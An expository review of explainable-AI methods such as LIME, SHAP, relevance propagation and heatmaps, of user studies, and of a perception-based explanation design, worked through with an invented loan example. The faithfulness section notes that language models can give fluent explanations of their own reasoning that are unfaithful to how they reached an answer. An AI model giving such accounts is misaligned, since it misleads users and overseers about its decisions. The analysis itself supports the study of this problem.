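# Cognitive Psychology in the Design of AI Explanations, and the XAI 2.0 Agenda

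## Explainable AI and its first-generation methods

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research and a set of methods that aim to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It usually deals with opaque models, where people can inspect the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. Deep neural networks are the standard example. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that such a network can contain millions of interconnected variables, which makes its internal state very hard to convey to a layperson. Other models are opaque because their owners keep the details secret.

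Suppose a bank scores loan applications with such a model and refuses one. Several people may want an explanation, for different reasons. According to Wachter and colleagues, the applicant may want to understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a regulator who asks why one person did not get a loan from a data scientist debugging the model and a manager using it for business decisions. The bank also has legal reasons to explain its decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) names the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the EU General Data Protection Regulation among the laws that press banks to give clear reasons for a refusal. Lawyers have disputed how far the European law goes.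 Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it created no binding right to an explanation, but that organisations ought to give one anyway.

The manifesto by Longo and colleagues sets out 27 open problems for a second generation of explainable AI (XAI). Another attempt to renew the field draws on cognitive psychology, particularly the account of perception as selection, organisation and interpretation. Both react to a first generation of methods that dominated until about 2023, though there is no agreement on where that generation ends. Most of these methods are post hoc, meaning that an analyst applies them to a finished model rather than building a model simple enough to read. Most are also local, meaning that they explain a single output, such as one refusal, and not the model's general behaviour. They are still heavily used. *Current methods in explainable artificial intelligence and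 future prospects for integrative physiology* (Finzel, 2025) collected 67 papers from 2020 to 2024 that presented an XAI method, and more than half of them used SHAP, a technique from 2017.

### Attribution by changing the inputs

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. In the loan example, the features might be income, existing debt and years in the current job. One way to calculate these numbers is to change the inputs and measure how the output changes. This method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on any type of model and is called model-agnostic.

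LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, does it with a simple stand-in. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may be nearly straight close to any one point. The software first describes the case as a list of components that are present or absent, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It makes thousands of altered copies by switching random components off, runs the opaque model on every copy, and weights each copy by its closeness to the original. Then it fits a linear model g by minimising the sum

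Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f is the opaque model, z is an altered copy, z′ is the same copy written as a list of present and absent components, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z moves away from the original. A cap on the number of components, ten in several of the experiments, keeps the result readable. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

LIME's explanations depend heavily on the components the analyst chooses. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a list of present and absent image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". They also concede that a linear approximation will not fit a model that is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the method and its variants, reports that analysts commonly convert time series into features such as moving averages before applying LIME. A bank would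 have to do the same with a year of account balances.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaced some of LIME's rules of thumb with a result from game theory. Its method, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), treats the features as players dividing a payoff, which is the difference between the model's average output and its output for this applicant. To find income's share, SHAP reveals the features one at a time and measures how much the expected output changes when income is revealed. If features interact, the order matters, so SHAP averages over every order. Suppose a model deducts six points only when income is low and debt is high. For an applicant with both problems, compared with one who has neither, the whole deduction goes to whichever fact is revealed second, so averaging over the two orders assigns three points to each.

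Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive way of dividing a model's output among its features meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output. A missing feature must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more regardless of the other inputs, that feature's share must not fall. LIME with its usual settings can break the first or third condition. Computing SHAP values exactly takes a lot of computation because the formula runs over every subset of the features, so practical versions estimate them.

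For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, which a reader can check by hand. The figures that follow are invented. The bank's model starts from 20 points, adds 1 point per £1,000 of income and 2 points per year in the current job, and subtracts half a point per £1,000 of debt. The bank lends at 60 points or more.

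| Invented figures | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £40,000 | −10 |
| Debt | £18,000 | £10,000 | −4 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | −6 |
| Score | 45 | 65 | −20 |

The applicant scores 20 points below the average, and half of that gap comes from income.

### Attribution from inside the network

Other attribution methods use the network's internal structure. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as relevance and pass it backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed during the prediction. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same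 at every layer, down to the inputs. Many ways of dividing the relevance satisfy this conservation rule, so the rule alone does not determine the explanation, and Bach and colleagues present the method as a set of constraints that different algorithms can meet.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) contrasts the method with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. On a photograph of a scooter, relevance propagation marks the scooter, while sensitivity analysis marks stretches of empty street because motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score. For a linear model, the decomposition the paper describes gives each feature its weight times its value. For the invented applicant, this makes income worth +30, where SHAP made it worth −10. Both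 figures are correct, because income supplied 30 of the 45 points and also put the applicant 10 points below the average. A customer who saw either number without its baseline could easily misread it.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The bank might use one to check scanned payslips for forgery. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids. Each grid responds to some kind of pattern and preserves roughly where the pattern lies in the picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes how strongly the score for a class (here, "forged") responds to each grid, averages that response into one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and discards the negative values. The result is a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells in the paper's networks, which software stretches over the picture. In a photograph of a cat and a dog,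 the map for "cat" covers only the cat.

A heatmap, or saliency map, shows an attribution as colour over an image or sound. Heatmaps can expose a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and showed its predictions to 27 students. Ten of them trusted the model. After LIME highlighted the patches behind each prediction, three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The effect is large, but the researchers had planted a fault that image patches could show well, and all the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Other heatmaps are harder to interpret. Longo and colleagues describe one that marks the teeth of a 20-year-old whom a model has classed as a young adult. The viewer cannot tell whether the whiteness of the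 teeth or the smile mattered.

### Examples and counterfactuals

An example-based explanation shows similar cases instead of numbers. The bank could present four earlier applicants whom the model treats as similar to this one, all of whom were rejected, and leave the reader to work out what they have in common.

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. The invented model above gives the same result, since another £15,000 adds 15 points and brings the score to 60. The attribution table does not contain this information. Raising income to the average would cancel its attribution of −10 but still leave the score at 55, and paying off all the debt would raise the score only to 54.

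On this account, a counterfactual should ideally change as little as possible, but Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several because the person may be unable to make the smallest change. Here, an income of £39,000 together with £12,000 less debt would also reach 60 points. The usual assumption that everything else stays constant may not hold. For example, an applicant who gets the £45,000 by moving to a new employer goes back to zero years in the job, loses four points, and is refused again. For this sort of reason, Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating changes in income together with changes in career. Counterfactuals appeal to the bank because they describe how the decision depended on outside facts without disclosing how the model works.

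### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that it does not depend on whether the model was right. If the bank's model relied mostly on the applicant's postcode, but a separate text generator trained on human loan officers' letters produced a letter citing low income, the letter would be plausible but unfaithful. The applicant might then spend two years raising an income that hardly affected the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a predicted risk of reoffending.

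People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because they would already need to know how the model works. Researchers have to test the model itself. In an erasure test, for instance, they delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough for the important features to be known in advance, and it recovered more than 90 per cent of them. This is reassuring for simple classifiers, but it is harder to say how far the result applies to large networks. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any simplification loses information, and would rather researchers grade how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input.

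The distinction matters more now that systems can write their own explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the problem in large language models to training that favours explanations that sound right over faithful ones. A chatbot's fluent account of why it recommended refusing a loan is therefore weak evidence of how it reached that recommendation.

### What studies measure

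Experiments with people record at least five different outcomes, and the literature often treats success on one as success in general.

| Outcome | What the study records | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of preference, trust or helpfulness | The officer likes the explanation |
| Perceived understanding | Whether people feel that they understand the AI | The officer feels sure how the model works |
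| Forward simulation | Whether people can predict the AI's output from the input and the explanation | The officer predicts the model's verdict on a new file |
| Decision accuracy | Whether people's own final decisions are right | The officer lends to those who will repay |
| Appropriate reliance | Whether people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong | The officer overturns a mistaken refusal and lets a sound one stand |

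*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that people can prefer the type of explanation that helps them less in catching an AI's errors. Sixty-five participants judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded some percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right three times out of four. Each participant saw two kinds of explanation in turn, either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. The ingredient list was preferred by 63 per cent of participants and trusted more by 65 per cent. Perceived understanding and overall accuracy were about the same for both. But when the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer 48 per cent of the time with the ingredient list and 63 per cent with the similar plates.

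Forward simulation did not reveal this. Another 183 people predicted the AI's answers and were right 64 per cent of the time with either explanation. They also preferred the similar plates, whereas people in the decision task preferred the other explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it. The participants were online workers paid a few dollars to judge food, and a loan officer may behave differently, though the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

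Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a much larger set of experiments, in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same predictions, but the model was presented with either two features or eight, and with its internal weights visible or hidden. People who saw a two-feature model with visible weights were best at simulating its predictions, but they followed them no more closely than others did, even though doing so would have helped. When the model badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the weights corrected its errors less. A notice pointing out the unusual layout nearly eliminated this difference, which fits the researchers' view that the extra detail had overloaded people.

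An explanation that improves users' decisions is not necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

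### The complaint that brought psychology in

In 2017 such testing was rare. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users, which they called "the inmates running the asylum", a phrase from the software designer Alan Cooper. They scanned the reading list of a workshop on explainable AI and found 17 relevant papers. Eleven cited no behavioural research on how people explain things, and one had built its algorithm on such research. Fourteen had something to evaluate, and four of those had tested it on people. Miller and colleagues offered the scan only as an illustration. They gave LIME a score of zero for its use of social science but praised its inventors for running experiments with people.

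*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) then reviewed research the field had been missing, covering more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her loan usually has an alternative in mind. She may mean "why refuse it and not approve it?" or "why me and not my colleague?", and the answers differ. She expects one or two causes from a much longer list. A person explaining the refusal would also fit the explanation to what she seemed to know already, as people do in conversation.

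A full attribution table does poorly by this standard. It compares the applicant only with the average applicant, leaves the reader to select the relevant factors, and is the same for the applicant as for the data scientist. Counterfactuals do better on contrast at least. But Miller's evidence came mostly from people explaining things to other people, so new experiments were needed to test whether explanations with these properties also help someone catch a machine's mistake.

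## Why explanations might follow the stages of perception

In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2022) start from how people recognise things, whereas Miller had started from how people explain them. They agree with Miller that explanations should be contrastive, but they think most still point to raw features that mean little to a layperson. Their AI identifies the emotion in a recorded voice. The usual explanation for such a system is a heatmap over a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's frequencies over time, which few people outside engineering can read. Zhang and Lim wanted explanations built from things a listener already notices, such as loudness, and they based their design on the three-stage account of perception, which they call the perceptual process.

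### The three stages

Zhang and Lim illustrate the process with a person looking at a cat. Light from the whole scene reaches her eyes. In the selection stage, her attention picks out part of this input, here the cat's face. In the organisation stage, she groups the selected material into meaningful cues, here the ears, eyes and nose. A cue is any nameable property that helps to identify something.

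During interpretation, she compares the cues with what she knows and gives them a meaning or category. Zhang and Lim divide this stage into smaller steps. She recalls cats and dogs, along with their typical features, from long-term memory. She judges whether each cue is closer to the cat's version or the dog's, then settles on the animal whose features differ less from the cues overall. If the ears and eyes are much closer to a cat's and the nose is slightly closer to a dog's, she sees a cat.

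Each stage has a counterpart in the explanations that Zhang and Lim propose.

| Stage | Seeing a cat | Hearing an angry voice | What the explanation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Attention settles on the face | Attention settles on certain words | A heatmap of the parts that mattered most to the model |
| Organisation | Ears, eyes, nose | Loudness, pitch, speaking rate | The cues, by name |
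| Interpretation | More like remembered cats than dogs | More like angry voices than happy ones | The same sentence in another emotion, and how each cue differs |

### Where the stages come from

For the three stages, Zhang and Lim cite Carterette and Friedman's *Perceptual Processing* (1978), the ninth volume of the *Handbook of Perception*, without giving a chapter or page. The 404-page edited collection has ten chapters, grouped into parts on attention and selection, pattern processing, and illusions and disorders. These topics overlap considerably with the three stages, but the sequence doesn't appear in any heading. The chapter on pattern recognition describes templates, features, prototypes and several other theories, so psychologists at the time had more than one account of how recognition works.

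Berelson and Steiner defined perception in 1964 as the process by which people "select, organize and interpret sensory stimulation" (quoted in Severin and Tankard, *Communication Theories*, 1979). Their definition does not specify that one activity finishes before the next begins. Communication textbooks later made the order explicit. Macmillan's *The Perception Process*, for example, numbers the activities as steps one to three. Psychology textbooks do not all use the same list, and Macmillan's *Basic Concepts of Sensation and Perception* defines perception as organising and interpreting, without selection. Shrum, in *Perception*, remarks that usage differs across fields and that a consistent definition is hard to find.

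The three stages therefore look more like a teaching summary than a theory derived from experiments. Zhang and Lim have firmer support for their own application, because they also cite a model of vocal emotion by Kotz and colleagues. In that model, listeners extract acoustic features, detect meaningful relations among them, and relate the pattern to what they remember about emotions. The model describes the same task that Zhang and Lim's AI performs, and it would arguably have made a better foundation than the general formula.

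### Similar accounts

Several other accounts in the XAI literature use similar terms differently. Miller uses "selection" to mean the explainer's choice of what to mention, as when a loan officer cites an applicant's income and leaves out the rest of the file. Perceptual selection is done by the person receiving the explanation, as when the applicant's eye goes straight to the word "refused". A heatmap involves both, because the method determines which patches to highlight and the viewer notices only some of them.

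The closest match in wording is educational psychologist Richard Mayer's theory of learning from words and pictures, which he describes in *Cognitive Theory of Multimedia Learning* (2005) as selecting, organising and integrating. A student watching a narrated animation about lightning picks out the relevant words and images, arranges them into a chain of cause and effect, and connects the chain with what she already knows, such as that hot air rises. She ends up with a working idea of how storms form, whereas the person looking at the cat ends up with a category. Mayer tests the student's understanding by asking her to solve new problems. He also draws on different sources. In *Introduction to the Cognitive Theory of Multimedia Learning*, he traces the three processes to a model he published in 1996 and names research on memory and learning as the main influence.

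The concept of situation awareness comes from the study of pilots, ship's officers and other operators. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, which *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies to remotely operated ships, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will soon happen to them. An officer on shore might see a ferry on the screen, realise that it is crossing her vessel's path, and expect a collision within minutes. Recognising the shape as a ferry already takes selection, organisation and interpretation, so most of the perceptual process fits inside Endsley's first level, and nothing in the cat example corresponds to projection.

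XAI researchers have also built on Endsley's levels. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) matches them with explanations of the current state of the world, the AI's current decision, and what the AI is likely to do next. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) turns them into "what", "why" and "what if". Its counterfactual explanations belong to projection, whereas Zhang and Lim place counterfactuals under interpretation, so a designer who mixes the two schemes could easily end up using one explanation for both stages.

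### Two claims and an argument

Zhang and Lim conflate two claims in their introduction. They want explanations to be meaningful to people, which concerns how a designer lays out the explanation. They also want the AI's "thinking", meaning how the model computes its answer, to be human-like so that people will trust it.

Whether an explanation follows the stages of perception is independent of whether the network computes in those stages. For the network that checks scanned payslips for forgery, a designer could display a highlighted region, a list of cues such as font and spacing, and a comparison with a genuine payslip, without changing how the network operates. Another designer could build a network that computes in those stages but displays only "forged". Part of Zhang and Lim's own display changes only the layout. Their network processes a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands, and the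 display collapses these into one coloured bar aligned with the spoken words. The bar is easier to read than the spectrogram, but it doesn't make the network's computation more like a human's.

Experiments on users can test a layout, but human-like processing needs a separate justification. Zhang and Lim justify it by its effect on trust, which helps people only when the AI is trustworthy. They also mention that people have cognitive biases and limited working memory, and suggest that explanations may need to include why the AI departs from human reasoning.

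Psychology can contribute without either claim. *Artificial cognition* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) proposes studying AI systems the way psychologists have long studied the mind, which they cannot inspect directly either. The researcher carefully designs inputs, records the outputs, and infers the process that connects them. This approach borrows psychology's experimental method and leaves open whether the AI resembles a person.

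Zhang and Lim do not set out their case as a formal argument. Written as one, it needs four premises:

1. People perceive by selecting, organising and interpreting.
2. People find an explanation easier to understand when its parts match those stages.
3. An explanation can match the stages and still be faithful to the model.
4. People who understand an AI better make better decisions with it.

### Stages that overlap

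The first premise is questionable because what people know and want affects what they notice. This suggests that interpretation begins before selection is finished. Textbooks describe this influence. *The perception process*, from Central New Mexico Community College, lists needs, interests and expectations among the things that determine what people select. *Sensation and Perception*, from the University of Central Florida, distinguishes bottom-up processing, which builds perceptions from sensory input, from top-down processing, in which knowledge and experience shape them.

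Severin and Tankard describe two older experiments that illustrate the point. In 1957 Bagby used a device like a pair of binoculars to show a different picture to each eye, a setup in which people usually see one picture at a time. Twelve Mexicans and twelve Americans looked at ten pairs of scenes, one of which paired a bullfight with a baseball game. The Mexican scene dominated in 89 of 120 trials for the Mexican viewers and in 19 of 120 for the Americans. Toch and Schulte used the same method in 1961, showing violent and neutral pictures for half a second. Advanced police trainees reported about 9.4 violent pictures out of 18, and beginners on the same course reported about 4.7. Because the beginners had chosen the same career, the difference more likely came from the training than from the choice of career.

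Past experience therefore seems to influence even which of two pictures a person sees. But both experiments relied on what people said they saw, and a familiar scene may simply be easier to describe.

The best reply is to treat selection, organisation and interpretation as three jobs that need not happen one after another. A person may do them all at once, or look again at the ears after suspecting a cat, but still needs all three to recognise the animal. Macmillan takes this view in *The Perception Process*, numbering the steps but adding that each one influences the others.

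Zhang and Lim have some evidence that people do all three jobs. They asked 14 people to think aloud while judging the emotion in short voice clips. Before seeing the AI's answer, one noticed a questioning tone in the last word, another relied on the "flatness of the voice", and another imagined a neutral voice for comparison. Zhang and Lim describe this behaviour as unprompted, but every participant had already completed a tutorial covering all the types of explanation, so some may have learned the approach there. One spoke of "shrillness", a term from the system's list of cues.

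Giving up the fixed order weakens the case for the design a little, because there is then no particular reason to show people the heatmap first and the comparison last. If goals steer attention, one layout may not suit everybody. An engineer debugging the payslip checker and a loan officer deciding whether to call the applicant will look for different things in the same highlighted scan.

### Reading an explanation and perceiving an object

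The second premise is attractive because a listener who already judges voices by loudness and pitch can follow an explanation in those terms without learning new concepts. Mayer bases his research on a similar hypothesis, that lessons designed around how the mind works are more likely to produce real understanding. One of his reasons is that people can hold only about five to seven chunks of information in mind at a time, which makes clear structure especially important.

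But reading an explanation is a different task from perceiving the thing explained. Most people can hear that a voice is angry without much thought. Working out that a coloured bar marks the words that most affected a network's output is more like reading a diagram, and the reader learns about the network, not the voice. One of Zhang and Lim's participants thought the bar showed the rise and fall of the speaker's tone. She could see the bar but didn't know the convention for reading it, and matching an explanation to the stages of perception doesn't teach that convention.

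Zhang and Lim could answer that people often move back and forth between the two tasks. Another participant replayed the highlighted words and judged their intonation again, then decided that the highlighting was inaccurate. The explanation guided how that person listened the second time, so an explanation suited to how people listen could well have helped. This answer works only where there is something to perceive, such as a recording, a photograph or a scanned payslip, so it does not apply to the loan model, whose inputs are figures in a file. Zhang and Lim accept a similar limit and distinguish perceptual tasks from more complex decisions, such as a doctor's reasoning about diseases.

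Mayer's theory offers a different defence, since on his account people who read explanatory material also select, organise and connect it with what they know. This is a good reason to present relevant material in a clear order, but a weaker reason to present a heatmap, then cues, then a comparison, because many other orders would be just as clear. A clear layout also won't help a loan officer who skips the explanation. Mayer found that removing unnecessary material from a lesson did not always help. Some students still struggled, perhaps because they were not making the effort, so his team began adding prompts, such as asking them to write a summary.

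Mayer's team runs experiments that suggest how to test the premise. They compare people who learn from a basic lesson with people who learn from the same lesson plus one feature. A test of perceptual layout would have to be stricter, changing only the arrangement while keeping the AI and the information constant. Comparing a heatmap alone with a heatmap plus cues would not be enough, because people who see the cues also have more information.

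Bie, Wang and Long (2026), in *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction*, warn more generally that many classical theories in psychology grew out of research on how people deal with each other, and that researchers still dispute whether the assumptions carry over to machines. Their example is the desire for autonomy. The warning applies more to Miller's findings about conversation than to an account of how someone recognises a cat, but it is a reason to test both directly.

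### Models that do not work in stages

An ordinary voice classifier may get from a spectrogram to "angry" through thousands of learned patterns, none of which corresponds to loudness or speaking rate. An explanation in terms of selection, cues and comparison would then be plausible but unfaithful to how the classifier works. Taylor and Taylor quote a 2017 interview in which Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said that people asked about a decision often generate their reasons afterwards, and that these may not be the true ones. He said engineers could reproduce the problem by training one system to give answers and another to explain them.

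Zhang and Lim's solution is to build the stages into the model. Their system, RexNet, is a neural network that calculates cues and compares them across emotions to reach its final answer. It chose the right emotion out of eight 78.5 per cent of the time, against 75.7 per cent for an ordinary network. The comparison used recordings of 24 actors reading fixed sentences, so this small advantage may not carry over to everyday speech, but the result suggests that human-like stages don't have to make a model less accurate.

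It is harder to establish whether the resulting explanation is faithful. RexNet first predicts the emotion and derives its heatmap from that prediction, so a form of interpretation comes before selection. The last stage receives the cue differences and an internal summary of the initial prediction, which Zhang and Lim liken to intuition. Information can therefore reach the final answer through the summary, bypassing the cues. The initial prediction was right 79.5 per cent of the time, so the accuracy of the final answer is weak evidence of how much the cues contributed to it.

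Zhang and Lim ran an erasure test on the heatmaps. Removing the highlighted areas reduced accuracy by 14.9 per cent for an ordinary heatmap and 13.7 per cent for a contrastive one, and they conclude that those areas are "somewhat important" to the model. This modestly supports the selection part of the explanation, but it does not show whether the final answer depends on loudness or pitch in the way the explanation implies.

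The experimental approach of Taylor and Taylor suggests a check that doesn't require rebuilding the model. A researcher could give an ordinary classifier the same sentence at several volumes, keep everything else constant, and see whether the predicted emotion changes. If it does, an explanation that mentions loudness has some basis in the model's behaviour. If it never does, the designer has to drop loudness from the explanation or change the model. The claims about layout and processing are therefore connected, because a designer who wanted only a friendlier layout may have to alter the model to keep the explanation accurate.

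Even if an explanation is faithful and people understand it, the fourth premise may still be false. The loan officer may understand exactly why the network classed a payslip as forged and still accept the verdict when it is wrong. In their apartment-price experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar gap between understanding a model and using it well.

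## Selection and what heatmaps draw attention to

Designers use heatmaps to steer the first stage of perception, so that viewers look at the parts of an image that mattered most to the model. Whether viewers look there depends on what controls their attention, and psychologists distinguish two influences. Stimulus-driven attention goes to whatever stands out, such as a red stamp on a grey payslip, even if the viewer has no interest in it. Goal-driven attention depends on the viewer's task, so a loan officer checking an applicant's salary looks for the line with the total, however plain it is.

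The term "saliency map" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. In vision science, a saliency map predicts from the picture alone where people will look. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), for example, uses software of this kind as its reference for stimulus-driven attention. In XAI, a saliency map is a heatmap that marks what influenced the model. The red stamp would score highly on the first kind of map but might have no effect on the network that checks for forgery. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, describes an experiment by Colin and colleagues that used the first kind in place of the second. People who saw these maps were worse at predicting an AI's answers than people who saw no map.

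### Colour, contrast and sparsity

Stimulus-driven attention makes strong colour both effective and risky. *Lattice Menu* (2025) tested menus that people operate by moving their eyes between small markers on a screen. Red markers stand out more than white ones, but users complained that they caused "unintended gaze shifts", and five people reported more eye fatigue. Menu markers are much simpler than a heatmap, but heatmap designers probably face the same trade-off. The colour has to be strong enough to notice without pulling the eye back whenever the viewer tries to check the rest of the picture. Since the eye goes to the strongest colour whether or not it deserves attention, designers should reserve that colour for the highest attributions.

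Users also need to be able to read the details relevant to their goals. If a solid red patch covers the salary on a scanned payslip, the loan officer can see that the area mattered but cannot read the figure. Showing the heatmap beside the scan avoids this problem.

Different viewers may benefit from different heatmaps. Müller reviews a study of radiologists diagnosing bone fractures, in which the more expert ones benefited from finely detailed maps, while the less expert ones did better with ordinary heat colours than with a red and blue code for "fracture" and "no fracture". Another experiment found no difference between colouring the important areas and blurring the rest, and Müller concludes that the effect of visual style is small.

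Sparsity is the degree to which a heatmap concentrates on a few pixels. A sparse map gives viewers less to search but may omit something they need. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) varied sparsity by training image classifiers in three ways. The first classifier learned from ordinary images. The second learned from images with small changes designed to fool it, which made its heatmaps sparser. The third was trained like the second, with an added step that smoothed the patterns inside the network. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision then rated 60 maps each, without knowing which classifier had produced them.

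Students rated, on a five-point scale, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. Maps from the ordinary classifier averaged 2.08, those from the sparse one 2.99 and those from the smoothed one 3.33. Students often described the sparse maps as "sharper but incomplete". When they saw the maps side by side, 58 per cent preferred the smoothed version.

More worryingly, the students trusted the smoothed classifier's answers more than the ordinary one's, by 3.14 to 2.02, although it was less accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy was about 80 per cent on both sets of images in the study, against about 90 per cent for the ordinary classifier. It resisted deliberate tampering far better, but a student could not have known that from looking at a heatmap. Bhusal and colleagues collected only opinions, so the study does not show whether the students understood the smoothed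 classifier any better.

Müller's review includes an experiment that measured how well chess players performed with different heatmaps. One type helped experienced players choose their moves. Two other types made them play worse because these heatmaps highlighted either too few positions or too many.

### Where, but not what

Even a heatmap with good colours and the right amount of detail shows only a location, and Longo and colleagues point out that the viewer has to supply the meaning. In their example of the 20-year-old's highlighted teeth, the model could be relying on whiteness or on the smile, which would lead to different mistakes. A model that relies on whiteness may class a 60-year-old with whitened teeth as a young adult, while one that relies on the smile may misclassify a solemn 20-year-old. Stronger colours or sharper edges would not show which feature the model uses, because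 the whiteness and the smile occupy the same pixels.

Sometimes the location a heatmap highlights is enough to reveal a fault. The manifesto also describes a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark that often appeared in horse photographs. A heatmap exposes this fault immediately, because nothing about a watermark could be a good reason for the answer "horse".

Müller describes the same limit as knowing where the AI is attending without knowing what it does with the information. One of the experiments she reviews resembles the manifesto's example. People estimated the exact ages of faces with an AI's help. Heatmaps did not improve their estimates, and distorted heatmaps did no worse than normal ones. Müller suspects that people already knew where to look but had trouble estimating an exact age from wrinkles.

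### The missing question

A viewer may also need to know which choice a heatmap explains. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two things that most maps leave unstated: the reference class, meaning the alternative that the model rejected, and the level of detail, meaning whether the map explains a narrow class such as "husky" or a broad one such as "dog". A map that highlights the texture of a husky's fur might explain why the model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". Without a label, the viewer has to guess which choice the map explains. The payslip checker has the same problem, because a highlighted smudge could explain why it called the scan forged rather than genuine, or forged rather than merely blurred.

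Elisha and colleagues propose four tests of whether a map is faithful to the particular question, such as why the model predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". For this question, their software blacks out the most strongly highlighted 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step it subtracts the model's probability for "husky" from its probability for "shih-tzu". If the result is high across the steps, the map marked pixels that separated the two breeds.

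This improves on a test that tracks only the probability of "husky", which could fall just because the dog has disappeared. But none of the four tests involves people looking at the map. Viewers may still compare the map with their own expectations, as *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes. The contrastive heatmaps that Zhang and Lim built into RexNet also did not help its users. Printing the question above the map would at least let viewers know what it compares.

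### Where people look

Some researchers judge heatmaps by how closely they match human attention. In the most detailed comparison, *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 62 people as they looked at 160 photographs from 20 categories, including lemons, zebras and sofas. Participants first named each object aloud as quickly as they could. Later they saw the same photographs with the correct labels and had to type an explanation of how to recognise each object, as if for a young child.

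For each person and photograph, the researchers fitted a statistical model of which regions the eyes visited and in what order. They then sorted people with similar patterns into two groups. "Focused" viewers concentrated on a small area, while "explorative" viewers scanned more widely, and each style had advantages.

| | Focused viewers | Explorative viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to name the object | 945 milliseconds | 1,015 milliseconds |
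| Experts' rating of the explanation for teaching a beginner, out of 7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| How often other people guessed the category from the explanation alone | 63% | 53% |

A person's style in the naming task did not predict their style in the explanation task, and people generally scanned more widely when explaining. The photographs were the same in both tasks, so this difference reflects goal-driven attention. It also means there is no single map of human attention for a heatmap to match. But the tasks differed in other ways. Naming took about a second, whereas people explained for as long as they liked, had already seen the photographs, and were told to include enough information for a beginner.

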